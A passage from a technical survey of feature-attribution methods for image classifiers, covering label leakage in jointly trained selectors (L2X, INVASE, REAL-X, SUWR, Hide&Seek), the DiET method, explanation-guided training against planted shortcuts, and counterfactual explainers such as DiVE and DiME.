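| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10% of random guessing, but the exact figure may be unreliable because the evaluator almost never trains on an image with one visible pixel. A coin toss for each of the 784 pixels leaves roughly 350 to 430 of them visible. Jethani and colleagues found only small differences between EVAL-X and 2,048 separate models, one for every possible subset of features, but they made that comparison only on the synthetic data, which has 11 features. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because one pixel doesn't contain enough information to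 identify a digit 96% of the time.

The synthetic datasets give stronger evidence, because the relevant features are known. These are the results for the dataset described above:

| Method | How often it selected x₁₁ | Relevant features selected | Selected features that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3% | 78.5% | 22.0% |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 80.6% | 1.3% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 98.4% | 10.7% |

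REAL-X also found x₁₁ every time in the other two datasets of this kind. According to the lemma, the jointly trained methods should never select it at the optimum. They sometimes did because INVASE's training did not reach the optimum and L2X could select more features than it needed. However, REAL-X had more false alarms than INVASE.

Two radiologists also ranked the masks for 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had a mean rank of 1.08, and the best jointly trained method had 2.29. The ranking is mainly evidence of plausibility, since the radiologists judged what they themselves would need to make the diagnosis.

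### Maps made for a chosen class

SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM can also reveal the label, even though they have no jointly trained predictor. They produce a different map for each class, so someone has to choose which class to explain. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that if the chosen class is the true label, the top-ranked features can predict that label better than the complete input does. Evidence for the other classes ranks low and drops out. In their example, a hospital note reads "denies chest pain", and leaving out "denies" might raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%.

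Tests on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes used an evaluator trained on random masks. On all three kinds of data, many of the class-dependent methods scored higher than the complete input. Evaluator errors could explain some of the difference, but it was larger than the difference for methods that provably can't leak the class on average.

Explaining the predicted class instead of the true one removes this average advantage, though a map can still make the prediction look more certain than it is. Jethani and colleagues recommend "distribution-aware" methods, which favour features that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to their values for the complete input. When explaining predicted classes, these methods did best on the heart recordings and the retinal photographs, but LIME and a variant of SHAP did best on the notes. On the heart recordings,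 REAL-X only narrowly beat Grad-CAM, with an average log-likelihood of −0.068 against −0.069.

A map for one class can still be faithful, because it may correctly show what raised that class's score, but it is a mistake to treat its top-ranked pixels as all the evidence. If a hospital tag counts against the predicted class, it could be at the bottom of the ranking, where an engineer searching for it would not look.

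### Choosing pixels without looking at the rest

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, set a stricter standard. A selector has no leakage if, and only if, the probability of each selection depends solely on the values that it reveals. They illustrate a violation with two independent features, each 0 or 1, and a label equal to their sum:

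| x₁ | x₂ | Revealed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x₂ = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each of the four displays goes with only one label, so a predictor can always be right even though five of the eight values stay hidden. One number isn't enough to work out the sum, but the choice of what to reveal supplies the missing information.

Their own method, SUWR, reveals features in steps. Each step depends only on the values already revealed, and the selector can't undo a choice. It therefore has to make its first choice before seeing any of the image, in the same way for every image. The researchers concede that this is counterintuitive but show that preventing leakage often requires it. On small pictures of clothing, SUWR was more accurate with six patches than a method that shows the same patches of every image was with ten.

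In a test with ten binary features, L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded the calculated maximum accuracy for any leakage-free method revealing the same number of features, so all three leak. REAL-X's predictor can't learn a code from the selector's masks, but its selector still receives the whole input. Suppose the label is 1 if at least one of two marks is present, and all four combinations are equally common. If either or both marks are present, the selector can reveal just one of them, which is enough to determine the label. If neither is present, it has to reveal both places. It therefore reveals an average of 1.25 places for perfect accuracy. A leakage-free selector needs an average of at least 1.5, because when only one mark is present, it sometimes reveals the empty place first.

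Showing someone the mark that determines the answer seems like a good explanation, so this kind of leakage is much less damaging than a code. The stricter standard does give SUWR a guarantee, since its predictor can't use anything outside the revealed pixels. But the guarantee covers only SUWR's own predictions, so an engineer who needs to explain an existing network would have to replace the network to get it.

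### Random values in place of a blank

A predictor can read a code only if it can tell hidden features from revealed ones. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, try to prevent this by replacing hidden features with random values instead of a blank. For each feature, the predictor receives

z = m·x + (1 − m)·r,

where x is the real value, r is a random draw from that feature's values in the data, and the selector chooses m between 0 and 1. Because m can change smoothly, the selector and predictor can train together by ordinary gradient descent. The cost of large m values starts near zero and grows during training, so that the system learns to predict before it learns to hide.

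The paper also extends the theory of omitted features. If a feature such as x₁₁ matters only through its sign, a jointly trained pair can blank it whenever it is positive and treat the blank as meaning "positive". The pair can then hide the feature at least half the time without losing accuracy. INVASE identified x₁₁ as important in about 51% of cases, close to this prediction, and L2X in about 58%. The median for Hide&Seek and REAL-X was 100%. Hide&Seek stayed above 99.4% even when the features were strongly correlated.

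The proof that leakage is impossible requires replacement values that fit the features left visible. Hide&Seek draws each value separately, which is much easier but means the proof no longer applies. This is probably a bigger problem for images than for the 11-number datasets, because separately drawn pixels look like speckle, which a network could learn to detect. The method also counts a feature as selected only if m is above 0.5, so at m = 0.4 a feature counts as hidden even though 40% of its value still reaches the predictor.

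The image test doesn't settle this because it has no known correct explanation to compare against. Ellinson and colleagues trained on handwritten 3s and 8s and judged by eye that Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the left-hand arcs that turn a 3 into an 8. In the three tasks with a control-flow feature, which used real credit card data with artificial labels, 28% to 39% of the features Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant.

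Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, which contradicts Oosterhuis and colleagues, because the two papers use the term differently. REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code, but its selector still uses values it doesn't reveal. Hide&Seek's selector also receives the whole input, so Hide&Seek would almost certainly fail the stricter standard of Oosterhuis and colleagues.

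### A revealed tag that the network ignores

Even a mask without any leakage can raise a false alarm, though this claim again rests on argument, not experiment. Suppose every dog photograph in a training set carries a tag, no cat photograph does, and a network has learned to recognise the animals and ignore the tag. Someone then trains REAL-X or SUWR to predict this network's answers from a few revealed pixels. On these photographs, the tag's corner predicts every answer, and revealing it takes fewer pixels than revealing a dog. The objective therefore favours a mask that shows the corner. EVAL-X would give this mask a high score because the pixels' values do predict the answers.

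The same mask would be faithful for a network that relied on the tag. The objective can't distinguish the two networks, because they give the same answer for every training image. Telling the networks apart requires images in which the two cues conflict, as with the birds and their backgrounds.

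## Retraining a classifier so that its attributions show the signal

A selector that predicts a network's answers from a few pixels may choose pixels that the network ignores. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, retrain the network instead of using a separate selector. Their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), produces a copy of the network that gives the same answers as the original when the uninformative parts of an image are hidden. It also produces a mask for each image, showing the parts that the copy still needs.

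Part of the motivation came from BlockMNIST, where heat maps highlighted a patch unrelated to the class. Bhalla and colleagues call such maps unfaithful, arguing that a feature with no information about the label can't help predict it. Their argument concerns what a model could usefully rely on, which may differ from what a given model does rely on.

### Signal and distractor

For every image x, Bhalla and colleagues define a mask m that is 1 for pixels belonging to the signal and 0 for pixels belonging to the distractor. Writing x ⊙ m for the image with only the signal pixels left, the mask has to meet three conditions:

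1. The signal carries all the information about the label y that the whole image carries: p(y | x ⊙ m) = p(y | x).
2. The distractor carries none: p(y | x ⊙ (1 − m)) = p(y).
3. No mask with fewer pixels meets conditions 1 and 2.

Such a mask always exists, because keeping every pixel meets the first two conditions. The three conditions do not refer to a model, and Bhalla and colleagues propose the masks that meet them as the ground truth for feature attributions. In their example of cows and camels, the animals are signal and the sky is a distractor, but sand behind the camels also counts as signal if it predicts the label.

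### The smallest mask that keeps the output

The attribution method does refer to a model. It looks for the mask with the fewest pixels for which

average of ‖f(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ q) − f(x)‖₁ ≤ ε,

where f(x) is the model's list of class probabilities, q is a replacement image drawn from some distribution Q, and ε is a small tolerance. If the model gives 0.90 for "camel" and 0.10 for "cow" on the full image, and 0.88 and 0.12 on the masked one, the difference is 0.04.

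The choice of Q matters because a network may react to the replacement itself, as in deletion tests. The mask then has to keep the sky only because replacing it would create a grey rectangle. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fix Q in advance and look for networks that are Q-robust, meaning that no other replacement distribution would give smaller masks on average.

Their theorem states that the smallest masks equal the ground-truth masks under three assumptions. The network must be Q-robust. It must also be Bayes-optimal, meaning that it outputs the true probabilities p(y | x) for every image the data can contain. Finally, the dataset must have a non-redundant signal, meaning that the smallest mask meeting condition 1 also meets condition 2.

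To see why, suppose the replacement pixels are distractors from other real images. The combined image is still realistic, so a Bayes-optimal network gives the correct probabilities for it. Since the new distractor is uninformative, these probabilities equal p(y | x ⊙ m). The smallest mask that preserves the output is therefore the smallest one that meets condition 1, and by the non-redundancy assumption, that mask is the ground truth. A Q-robust network needs no more pixels with its own Q than with these ideal replacements. The argument relies on one image's signal fitting into another's distractor, which is doubtful if the signal's position varies between images.

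### Two losses, minimised in turn

Standard networks are not Q-robust, so DiET tunes a copy to become so. Let f_b be the original network, f_v the copy, and x_m the image with everything outside the mask replaced. The masks minimise the average of

‖m‖₁ + λ₁ ‖f_v(x) − f_v(x_m)‖₁,

which charges for every pixel kept and for every change in the copy's output. The copy's weights minimise the average of

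‖f_v(x) − f_v(x_m)‖₁ + λ₂ ‖f_b(x) − f_v(x)‖₁,

which asks the copy to treat masked and full images alike while matching the original on full images. Both λ₁ and λ₂ are 1 in the experiments. The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Start with f_v identical to f_b and with masks that keep every pixel.
2. Hold the copy fixed and adjust the masks until their loss stops falling.
3. Round the masks to 0 or 1, keeping a smaller share of the pixels than in the previous round.
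4. Hold the masks fixed and adjust the copy's weights until their loss stops falling, then return to step 2.

The whole hidden area is filled with a single colour, drawn from a normal distribution around the dataset's average colour. Because the masks and the copy of the classifier adapt to each other, they could in principle develop a code, as jointly trained selectors do. Bhalla and colleagues do not use randomly masked images to check for one.

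### A faint patch on chest X-rays

The main test uses chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". The researchers added a small, barely perceptible patch of noise at a random place on every normal image and trained a ResNet-18. In one of the clearest reliance checks in this literature, they then put the patch on the pneumonia images instead, and accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The network therefore followed the patch in every case, even against the evidence in the lungs.

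For a patch of n pixels, the score is the intersection over union of the patch and the n highest-ranked pixels in the explanation. The table also includes Hard MNIST, described below, and networks that the researchers deliberately trained to give misleading gradients.

| Method | X-rays | Hard MNIST | X-rays, misleading gradients | Hard MNIST, misleading gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
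| FullGrad | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Gradient | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

A score of 0.82 means DiET found roughly 90% of the patch's pixels. FullGrad, which adds contributions from the network's inner layers to the pixel gradient, found about 70%. Bhalla and colleagues say Grad-CAM scored zero because it tends to highlight the centre of the image, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the patch's position was random.

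The X-ray result is good evidence for DiET, but not for the theorem. The researchers treat the patch as the signal and the rest of the X-ray as the distractor. Condition 2 would then require the rest of the X-ray to be uninformative about pneumonia, which is implausible because it shows the lungs. The reason to use the patch as the reference region is instead the flip from 100% to 0%, which is a fact about this network. The test therefore measures faithfulness to the model, and DiET did well on it.

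However, nobody ran DiET on a control network that had learned to diagnose pneumonia from the lungs and then showed that network images with the patch. DiET might mark the patch for that network too, and the 0.82 does not rule this out.

In the misleading-gradient test, an extra training term pushed the network's gradients towards an arbitrary block of pixels in the top left corner without lowering its accuracy. FullGrad's overlap on the X-rays dropped from 0.53 to 0.004, while DiET still reached 0.63. This gives DiET an advantage over gradient maps for anyone auditing a network from an untrusted supplier.

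### Digits, hair colour and glasses

Hard MNIST places a large handwritten digit somewhere on a coloured background, along with smaller stray digits and patches of noise. Only the large digit determines the label. DiET had the highest overlap of the methods in the table, at 0.46, but a B-cos network, which is designed so that its explanation follows from its own computation, reached 0.47. The B-cos network has no score on the X-rays because it failed to train properly on them. SHAP scored 0.04 on the digits and 0.02 on the X-rays.

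DiET's moderate score on the digits may be partly due to its coarse masks. The researchers lower the resolution to make the masks easier to read, but a coarse block can't follow a thin pen stroke. As with the shapes hidden in crowd scenes, the object is the only cue, so this test can't separate plausibility from faithfulness.

The third dataset consists of CelebA portraits sorted by hair colour into dark, blonde and grey, in which glasses are correlated with dark hair. It has no ground-truth region, and the researchers judged the maps by eye. Every method except the plain gradient marked the glasses in the dark-haired class. For blonde and grey hair, only DiET marked the hair, while the others marked the eyes. For grey hair, DiET also marked wrinkles and bow ties, which were correlated with grey hair although the researchers had not planted those correlations.

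Bhalla and colleagues count the marks on the eyes as errors because the eyes do not indicate hair colour. But if the network had learned that glasses mean dark hair, the presence or absence of glasses could also affect its prediction for a blonde person. Zhou and colleagues' joint effective region would include the eyes for this reason. Without a test of whether the network relies on the eye region for the blonde and grey classes, it's unclear which maps were right.

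A masking test gives some support to DiET's pixel rankings. When the researchers hid the 80% of pixels ranked least important, the tuned copy was still right 96% of the time. When they hid the 80% ranked most important, accuracy fell to 34%, about chance for three classes. Hiding a random 80% gave 59%. So the tuned copy does depend on the pixels in its masks, but the test provides little evidence about the original network.

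### Two patches and a network that uses one

An example with two cues is the easiest way to see whether discriminability amounts to faithfulness. Suppose every image has two patches of equal size, A and B, on a background unrelated to the class. Both patches are white in one class and black in the other.

| Pixels kept by the mask | Do they determine the label? (condition 1) | Are the hidden pixels uninformative? (condition 2) |
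|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | No, because B also gives the label |
| B only | Yes | No, because A also gives the label |
| A and B | Yes | Yes |

The data-based ground truth marks both patches, whatever the network does. If the network uses only patch A, changing patch B never affects its output, so a faithful mask marks only A. This mask has an intersection over union of only 0.5 with the data-based ground truth. A mask that marks both patches gets a perfect score, even though it wrongly indicates that the network uses B.

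The theorem does not cover this dataset, because one patch is enough for condition 1 while conditions 1 and 2 together require both. Bhalla and colleagues state this restriction, but it excludes much of what planted correlations are used to test. The signal is redundant when a tag that predicts the diagnosis appears next to a visible sign of the disease, or when a bird appears on a matching background.

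Bayes-optimality also does not guarantee that a network is sensitive to every informative part of the image, although Bhalla and colleagues expect this of a highly accurate network. In the example, a network can be perfectly accurate by using A, B or both.

Trained networks do behave like the one that uses only A. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. One class had a 0 and a car, and the other had a 1 and a truck. Four standard architectures learned the task perfectly. Replacing the photograph with one from another random image did not affect their predictions or the distribution of their output scores, while replacing the digit reduced their accuracy to chance. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs were informative too. The three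 conditions would therefore count both halves as signal, but a faithful map of any of the four networks would mark only the digit.

In another of these experiments, which used numbers instead of images, networks relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and did not use more complicated features that were always right. So a network may not learn extra cues even when they would improve its accuracy, and ordinary training can fail to produce a Bayes-optimal classifier.

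The amount of training data also affects which features a network relies on. According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026), networks move from simple spurious shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, once the improvement in prediction outweighs the added complexity of the rule. Two networks trained on 1,000 and 100,000 images from the same source could therefore rely on different features, even though the three conditions would define the same ground truth for both.

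The attribution method does better than the standard its inventors propose for judging it. For the network that uses A, the smallest mask that preserves the output is A, which is the faithful explanation.

Shapley values can also describe either the model or the data, as *True to the Model or True to the Data?* illustrates with health records. A linear model predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not from body mass index. The model-based version of SHAP, which fills in missing inputs independently of the known ones, gave body mass index no importance. The data-based version gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the two versions agree only if all the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are not independent.

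*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that the data-based version rests on a misconception. That seems too strict, because people sometimes want to understand the data rather than the model. In a simulation using cancer patients' gene activity, the data-based scores found more of the genes that determined the response to a drug. For applicants refused a loan, the model-based scores were more useful, since changing the features they ranked highest lowered the model's predicted risk much faster. Model-based scores are also more useful to an engineer who wants to know what her network relies on.

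### The same answers for different reasons

DiET explains the tuned copy, so its masks explain the original network only if the copy works the same way. Bhalla and colleagues report how often the two networks give the same answer, and call this faithfulness to the original. On full images, the copy agreed with the original on 99.6% of Hard MNIST, 100% of the X-rays and 99.5% of CelebA. With the distractors masked, agreement was 98.7%, 100% and 97.5%.

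These high numbers describe only the models' predictions. In the two-patch example, a copy that used B would make the same prediction on every image as an original that used A.

The losses could favor such a switch. Suppose the original network relies on patch A, which has 400 pixels, and ignores patch B, which has 100. A copy that relies on A and a copy that relies on B both match the original on full images, and both keep their output when the mask shows the patch they rely on. Their losses differ only in the term for the number of pixels kept, which is 300 lower for the copy that relies on B. The best solution under DiET's objective would then mark a patch that the original network ignores.

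The copy starts with the original's weights, and the first masks fit the original, so the copy probably rarely switches to a different signal. But a switch would do harm in the X-ray example. If a network diagnosed pneumonia from the lungs, its copy could give the same answers much more easily by using the tiny noise patch.

Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) observed something similar in *Good Teachers Explain*, where they trained student networks to imitate a teacher network. The teacher had learned to tell land birds from water birds by the bird itself. The students learned to match its output on photographs in which the background always fitted the bird, and some classified these photographs correctly while focusing on the background. On mismatched photographs, such as a water bird on land, four types of student agreed with the teacher only 55.5% to 59.0% of the time. Two unrelated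 classifiers might agree about half the time.

The researchers also trained the students to match the teacher's Grad-CAM maps, which raised agreement to between 64.4% and 68.7%. A copy that disagrees with its original on about a third of the critical images is still a poor substitute. Those students started from different weights and often had a different architecture, so DiET's copies should stay closer to their originals.

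Bhalla and colleagues' robustness figures nevertheless show that tuning changes how the network behaves. With strong random noise on the Hard MNIST images, the original network's accuracy was 17.6% and the tuned copy's was 61%. The two must therefore have given different answers for at least 43% of the noisy images, despite agreeing on 99.6% of the clean ones. Removing distractors changed the copy's output by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.107 for the original. The tuning is meant to reduce this effect, but it also removes any real sensitivity the original had to those regions before DiET draws its masks.

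One could settle most of these doubts for a given case by switching the patch to the other class and checking whether the copy's answers change along with the original's. Bhalla and colleagues report this test only for the original network. For the X-rays, the masks suggest that the copy would pass, since they mark the patch that the original relied on.

DiET also needs access to the network and its training data. In a trial on Hard MNIST, however, 1,500 unlabelled images worked almost as well as the full training set, giving 96.2% accuracy instead of 97.7% with 90% of the pixels masked. Bhalla and colleagues also warn that if DiET finds no spurious correlation, the data may still contain one that a different network would learn, which fits the two-patch example.

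### Training with human masks

DiET itself determines which pixels a network should rely on, whereas in explanation-guided learning, people mark the relevant region and training pushes the network or its explanations towards it. Researchers hope that a network whose heat map covers the right object will also base its decision on that object.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, combined four such training objectives. Let E be the human mask and a the model's attribution map.

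| Objective | What the training rewards | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The correct answer when only the region in E is visible | The input |
| Uncertainty | Equal probabilities for all answers when the region in E is hidden | The input |
| Invariance | Little attribution outside E: a small ‖a ⊙ (1 − E)‖₁ | The explanation |
| Alignment | A map similar to the mask: a high cosine similarity between a and E | The explanation |

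They tested the objectives on networks that answer questions about pictures. The results below are for CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes. The shifted test set has different proportions of answers for each type of question, so guessing from the question alone works less well. Plausibility is the rank correlation between human and model importance scores, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, shifted data | Plausibility |
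|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4% | 36.8% | 28.8 |
| Sufficiency | 71.9% | 40.9% | 16.3 |
| Uncertainty | 71.3% | 38.3% | 8.6 |
| Invariance | 71.4% | 38.9% | 28.6 |
| Alignment | 72.0% | 41.6% | 37.2 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 72.8% | 43.8% | 22.7 |

With random masks in place of human ones, accuracy on the shifted data fell to 33.3%, so the human masks did contribute something.

Ying and colleagues also examined about four million individual predictions. When the explanation was faithful by deletion-type scores, the prediction was correct about 90% of the time if the explanation was highly plausible and about 12.5% of the time if it was highly implausible. When the explanation was unfaithful, plausibility had almost no relation to correctness. They suggest that guidance improves accuracy by making faithful explanations more plausible.

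The table fits this account poorly. VisFIS had the highest accuracy, but its explanations were less plausible on average than those of the network trained on labels alone, and sufficiency improved accuracy while almost halving plausibility. These averages make it unlikely that accuracy improves mainly through plausibility, though they don't refute the pattern in individual predictions.

### Planted shortcuts in pictures of clothing

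In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested the four objectives and their combination on images with planted shortcuts. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs, with ten kinds of garment as the classes. The shortcut was a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background or a colour cast over the whole image. It matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. The researchers used a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

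The researchers checked in two ways what the networks relied on. On test images with random shortcuts, the unguided networks did worse the more reliable the shortcut had been in training. The researchers also showed the networks the garment alone and the shortcut alone, and subtracted the accuracy on the shortcut from the accuracy on the garment. A positive difference means the garment is the more useful cue to the network.

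The sufficiency objective changed the classifier's behaviour the most. It raised accuracy on the random-shortcut images by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and it shifted the ResNet's reliance from the shortcut to the garment when the shortcut was the square or a highly reliable background. It had less effect when the shortcut was the colour cast, which also covers the garment and so remains visible when everything else is hidden. Invariance and alignment, which act on the explanation, raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. These gains are best cases, because the researchers report results at the strength of each objective that gave the highest accuracy on those same images.

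The order was reversed for plausibility. Invariance and alignment raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points on average, while sufficiency raised it only modestly. The researchers used the plain gradient as the explanation during training and applied six methods afterwards. The gains were clearest for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. If the gains came only from the networks relying more on the garment, all six methods should reflect that. Part of the improvement therefore probably comes from the networks learning to produce better-looking gradients.

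Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, reached a similar view of penalties on attribution maps. They point out that the penalty and the classification loss can pull the weights in opposite directions, and that the maps may not accurately show what a network uses. Their method instead alternates between ordinary training and a step that makes the network's internal features for the whole image resemble those for the marked region. They trained networks to tell simple drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, from cats, which have round ones, and then tested them on the heads alone. With 100 training images, accuracy was 62% for training on labels, 61% with a penalty on gradients and 81% with their method. Their method also did best when they planted coloured or white squares that predicted the class. They concede that it can't force a network to use only the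 right reasons.

The combined objective was less successful on the clothing images than VisFIS had been on questions about pictures. It helped with the square in some settings, but often lost the gains of the best single objective and lowered accuracy on images with the familiar shortcut. That drop isn't necessarily bad, because a model can do well on those images by using the shortcut. The two studies also differ in task and type of shift, so the new results limit the earlier claim more than they refute it.

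### Fidelity without a winner

Dembinsky and colleagues also asked whether guided networks have more faithful explanations. They used the Decaying Degradation Score, a deletion test that removes pixels in two orders:

DDS = Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³, summed over steps i = 1 to n.

Mᵢ is 1 if the network still gives its original answer after the i-th step of removing the highest-ranked pixels, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is defined the same way for removing the lowest-ranked pixels. With a good ranking, the answer should change early when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and late when the lowest-ranked are. The cubed factor gives most of the weight to the early steps.

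How this score changed depended on the architecture and the explanation method, and the study found no consistent ranking of the objectives. For the ResNet, invariance and alignment improved some gradient-based maps, but less reliably than they had improved plausibility. The transformer's scores rose more often, particularly for methods that had started low. Neither the type of shortcut nor its reliability determined whether a score rose or fell.

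Sufficiency gave the sharpest contrast between the classifier's improvement and its fidelity scores. With the ResNet and a background that matched the garment 95% of the time, it improved accuracy on random backgrounds and increased reliance on the garment, but the fidelity score fell for all six explanation methods. With the 95% square, the combined objective also improved accuracy, increased reliance on the garment and moved the maps towards the garment, but fidelity fell.

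Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that guidance shifted the maps towards the garment more than it shifted the network's behaviour. The maps would then understate how much the network still used the square. The unguided network's map could score well because it correctly marked the square.

Another possible explanation is that sufficiency trains a network on images whose background is a flat average colour, and the deletion test fills removed pixels with the same colour. A network trained on such images may keep its prediction for longer as the test removes its most important pixels, which lowers the score even if the map is correct. A variant that added random noise instead of the flat colour gave similar results, which is some evidence against this explanation, but a network that tolerates missing pixels may also tolerate noise.

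Swapping the square's colour could decide between the two, because the square's position is known and the swap doesn't create an unfamiliar image. If the guided maps understate the network's reliance on the square, they should give it little attribution even when the swap still changes many of the network's answers. The study measured how much attribution fell on the garment, but relied on inspecting examples to judge whether attribution had moved away from the square.

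## Counterfactual face images with planted correlations

Swapping the colour of a planted square is a direct test of whether a network uses it, but someone has to suspect the square first. A counterfactual image explanation automates the search. It is the smallest realistic change to an image that changes the network's decision. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search as

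minimise d(x, x̃) such that f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M,

where x is the original image with a positive score f(x), x̃ is the altered image, d is a distance and M is the set of realistic images. Without the last condition, the search can end in an adversarial example, a change too faint to see that still flips the answer.

A heat map that highlights a mouth doesn't show whether raising or lowering its corners would increase the "smiling" score, but a counterfactual image shows that change. It can also add something that was absent, such as a beard that changes the prediction from "blond" to "not blond". Some heat maps provide part of this information. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, put a watermark on every face and made it bolder on most of the smiling ones. Signed LRP maps showed that a bold watermark counted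 against "not smiling", but they didn't show that its opacity was the reason.

### What the generator can draw

To keep the images realistic, most methods search through the outputs of an image generator, a separate model with its own training images. The invertible network used to explain Peeky and Stretchy was both the classifier and the generator, which avoided the problem of relying on a separate model.

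A generator trained on images without hospital tags probably can't draw one, so the explanation will leave the tag out even if the classifier relies on it heavily. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) acknowledge this limit in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*. The explanation can also show a change in a feature that the classifier ignores. For example, if every smiling face in the generator's training data is male, the generator may be unable to add a smile without making the face more masculine, even when the classifier doesn't use gender.

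*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to avoid changing spurious factors. This produces cleaner images, but it could hide the cue an auditor is looking for.

### DiVE and the smiling men

*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) introduced DiVE. An encoder compresses a face into 128 numbers, z, and a decoder turns them back into an image. DiVE looks for several small changes, ε, that alter the classifier's answer when z + ε is decoded into an image. It penalises changes to the pixels, large values of ε, and explanations that resemble each other.

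The researchers planted the correlation in the same way as an earlier test of a method called Progressive Exaggeration (PE). They trained one smile classifier on CelebA portraits in which the men smile and the women don't, and another on an unbiased version. They then used a separate network, which recognised gender perfectly, to count how often the counterfactual changed the person's gender. The last column gives the difference between the classifier's accuracy on men and on women, as a check on its reliance on gender.

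| Classifier and change | PE | xGEM+ | DiVE | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, to "smiling" | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Biased, to "not smiling" | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Unbiased, to "smiling" | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Unbiased, to "not smiling" | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

All three methods changed gender more often for the biased classifier than for the unbiased one, which serves as a control that many heat map tests lack. Rodríguez and colleagues call the accuracy gap the "ground truth" and favour the method whose score is closest to it. This is hard to justify because the gap and the score measure different things. A classifier can rely heavily on gender and still change its answer when only the mouth changes. The difference in a method's score between the two classifiers is more informative, but no method leads in both directions. For changes to "smiling",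 the difference is 0.16 for xGEM+, 0.12 for DiVE and 0.05 for PE. For changes to "not smiling", DiVE has the largest difference, at 0.29.

The study also reports that 89% of DiVE's "smiling" counterfactuals for the biased classifier were male, compared with 52% of PE's. If these figures describe the same images as the table, gender changed so rarely that at least 67% of DiVE's original images must have shown men, compared with at most 64% of PE's, so the two methods started from different faces.

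Rodríguez and colleagues also wanted to avoid "trivial" counterfactuals, such as explaining a smile classifier by adding a smile. Some versions of DiVE rank the 128 factors by their influence on the classifier and restrict which ones each explanation may change. This approach assumes that the most influential factors encode the labelled attribute. A strong planted correlation could make that assumption false, because the most influential factor might then be gender. For a classifier of young faces, 51% of the best version's counterfactuals changed the classifier's prediction without changing the person's apparent age group, compared with 19% for xGEM+ and 5% for PE. In a separate test with 20 human judges, DiVE led xGEM+ by only 42% to 38%.

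A further experiment used a generator that was not trained on the classifier's data. The researchers tied each of 16 letters to its own group of fonts and trained the generator on 32 other letters. DiVE still found images that changed the classifier's answer but not the letter. But the generator's training letters probably included similar fonts, so the result doesn't show that the generator could reveal a cue absent from its training data.

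### Correlation Difference

In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) consider the smiling-men test too extreme because it correlates two attributes completely and assumes all the others are independent. In CelebA, many of the 40 labelled attributes correlate to different degrees.

Their method, DiME, uses a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from images. DiME adds some noise to the face image and removes it step by step, using the classifier's gradient to move the image towards the other class. One explanation takes about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model. DiME changed the smile classifier's prediction for 97.6% of faces. DiVE changed it for 44.6%, and for 92.0% after the researchers gave it more optimisation steps.

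A common score for counterfactuals is the average number of attributes they change, where fewer is better. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that this penalises a method for exposing spurious correlations. They propose Correlation Difference (CD) instead. For a target attribute q and another attribute a, let c be their correlation in the training labels. A separate network records whether the counterfactual added each attribute (+1), removed it (−1) or left it alone (0). Let c′ be the correlation between the changes in q and the changes in a. Then

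CD = Σ |c − c′|, summed over the attributes a,

and lower is better. Here is an invented example with four faces:

| Face | Smile | Lipstick | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

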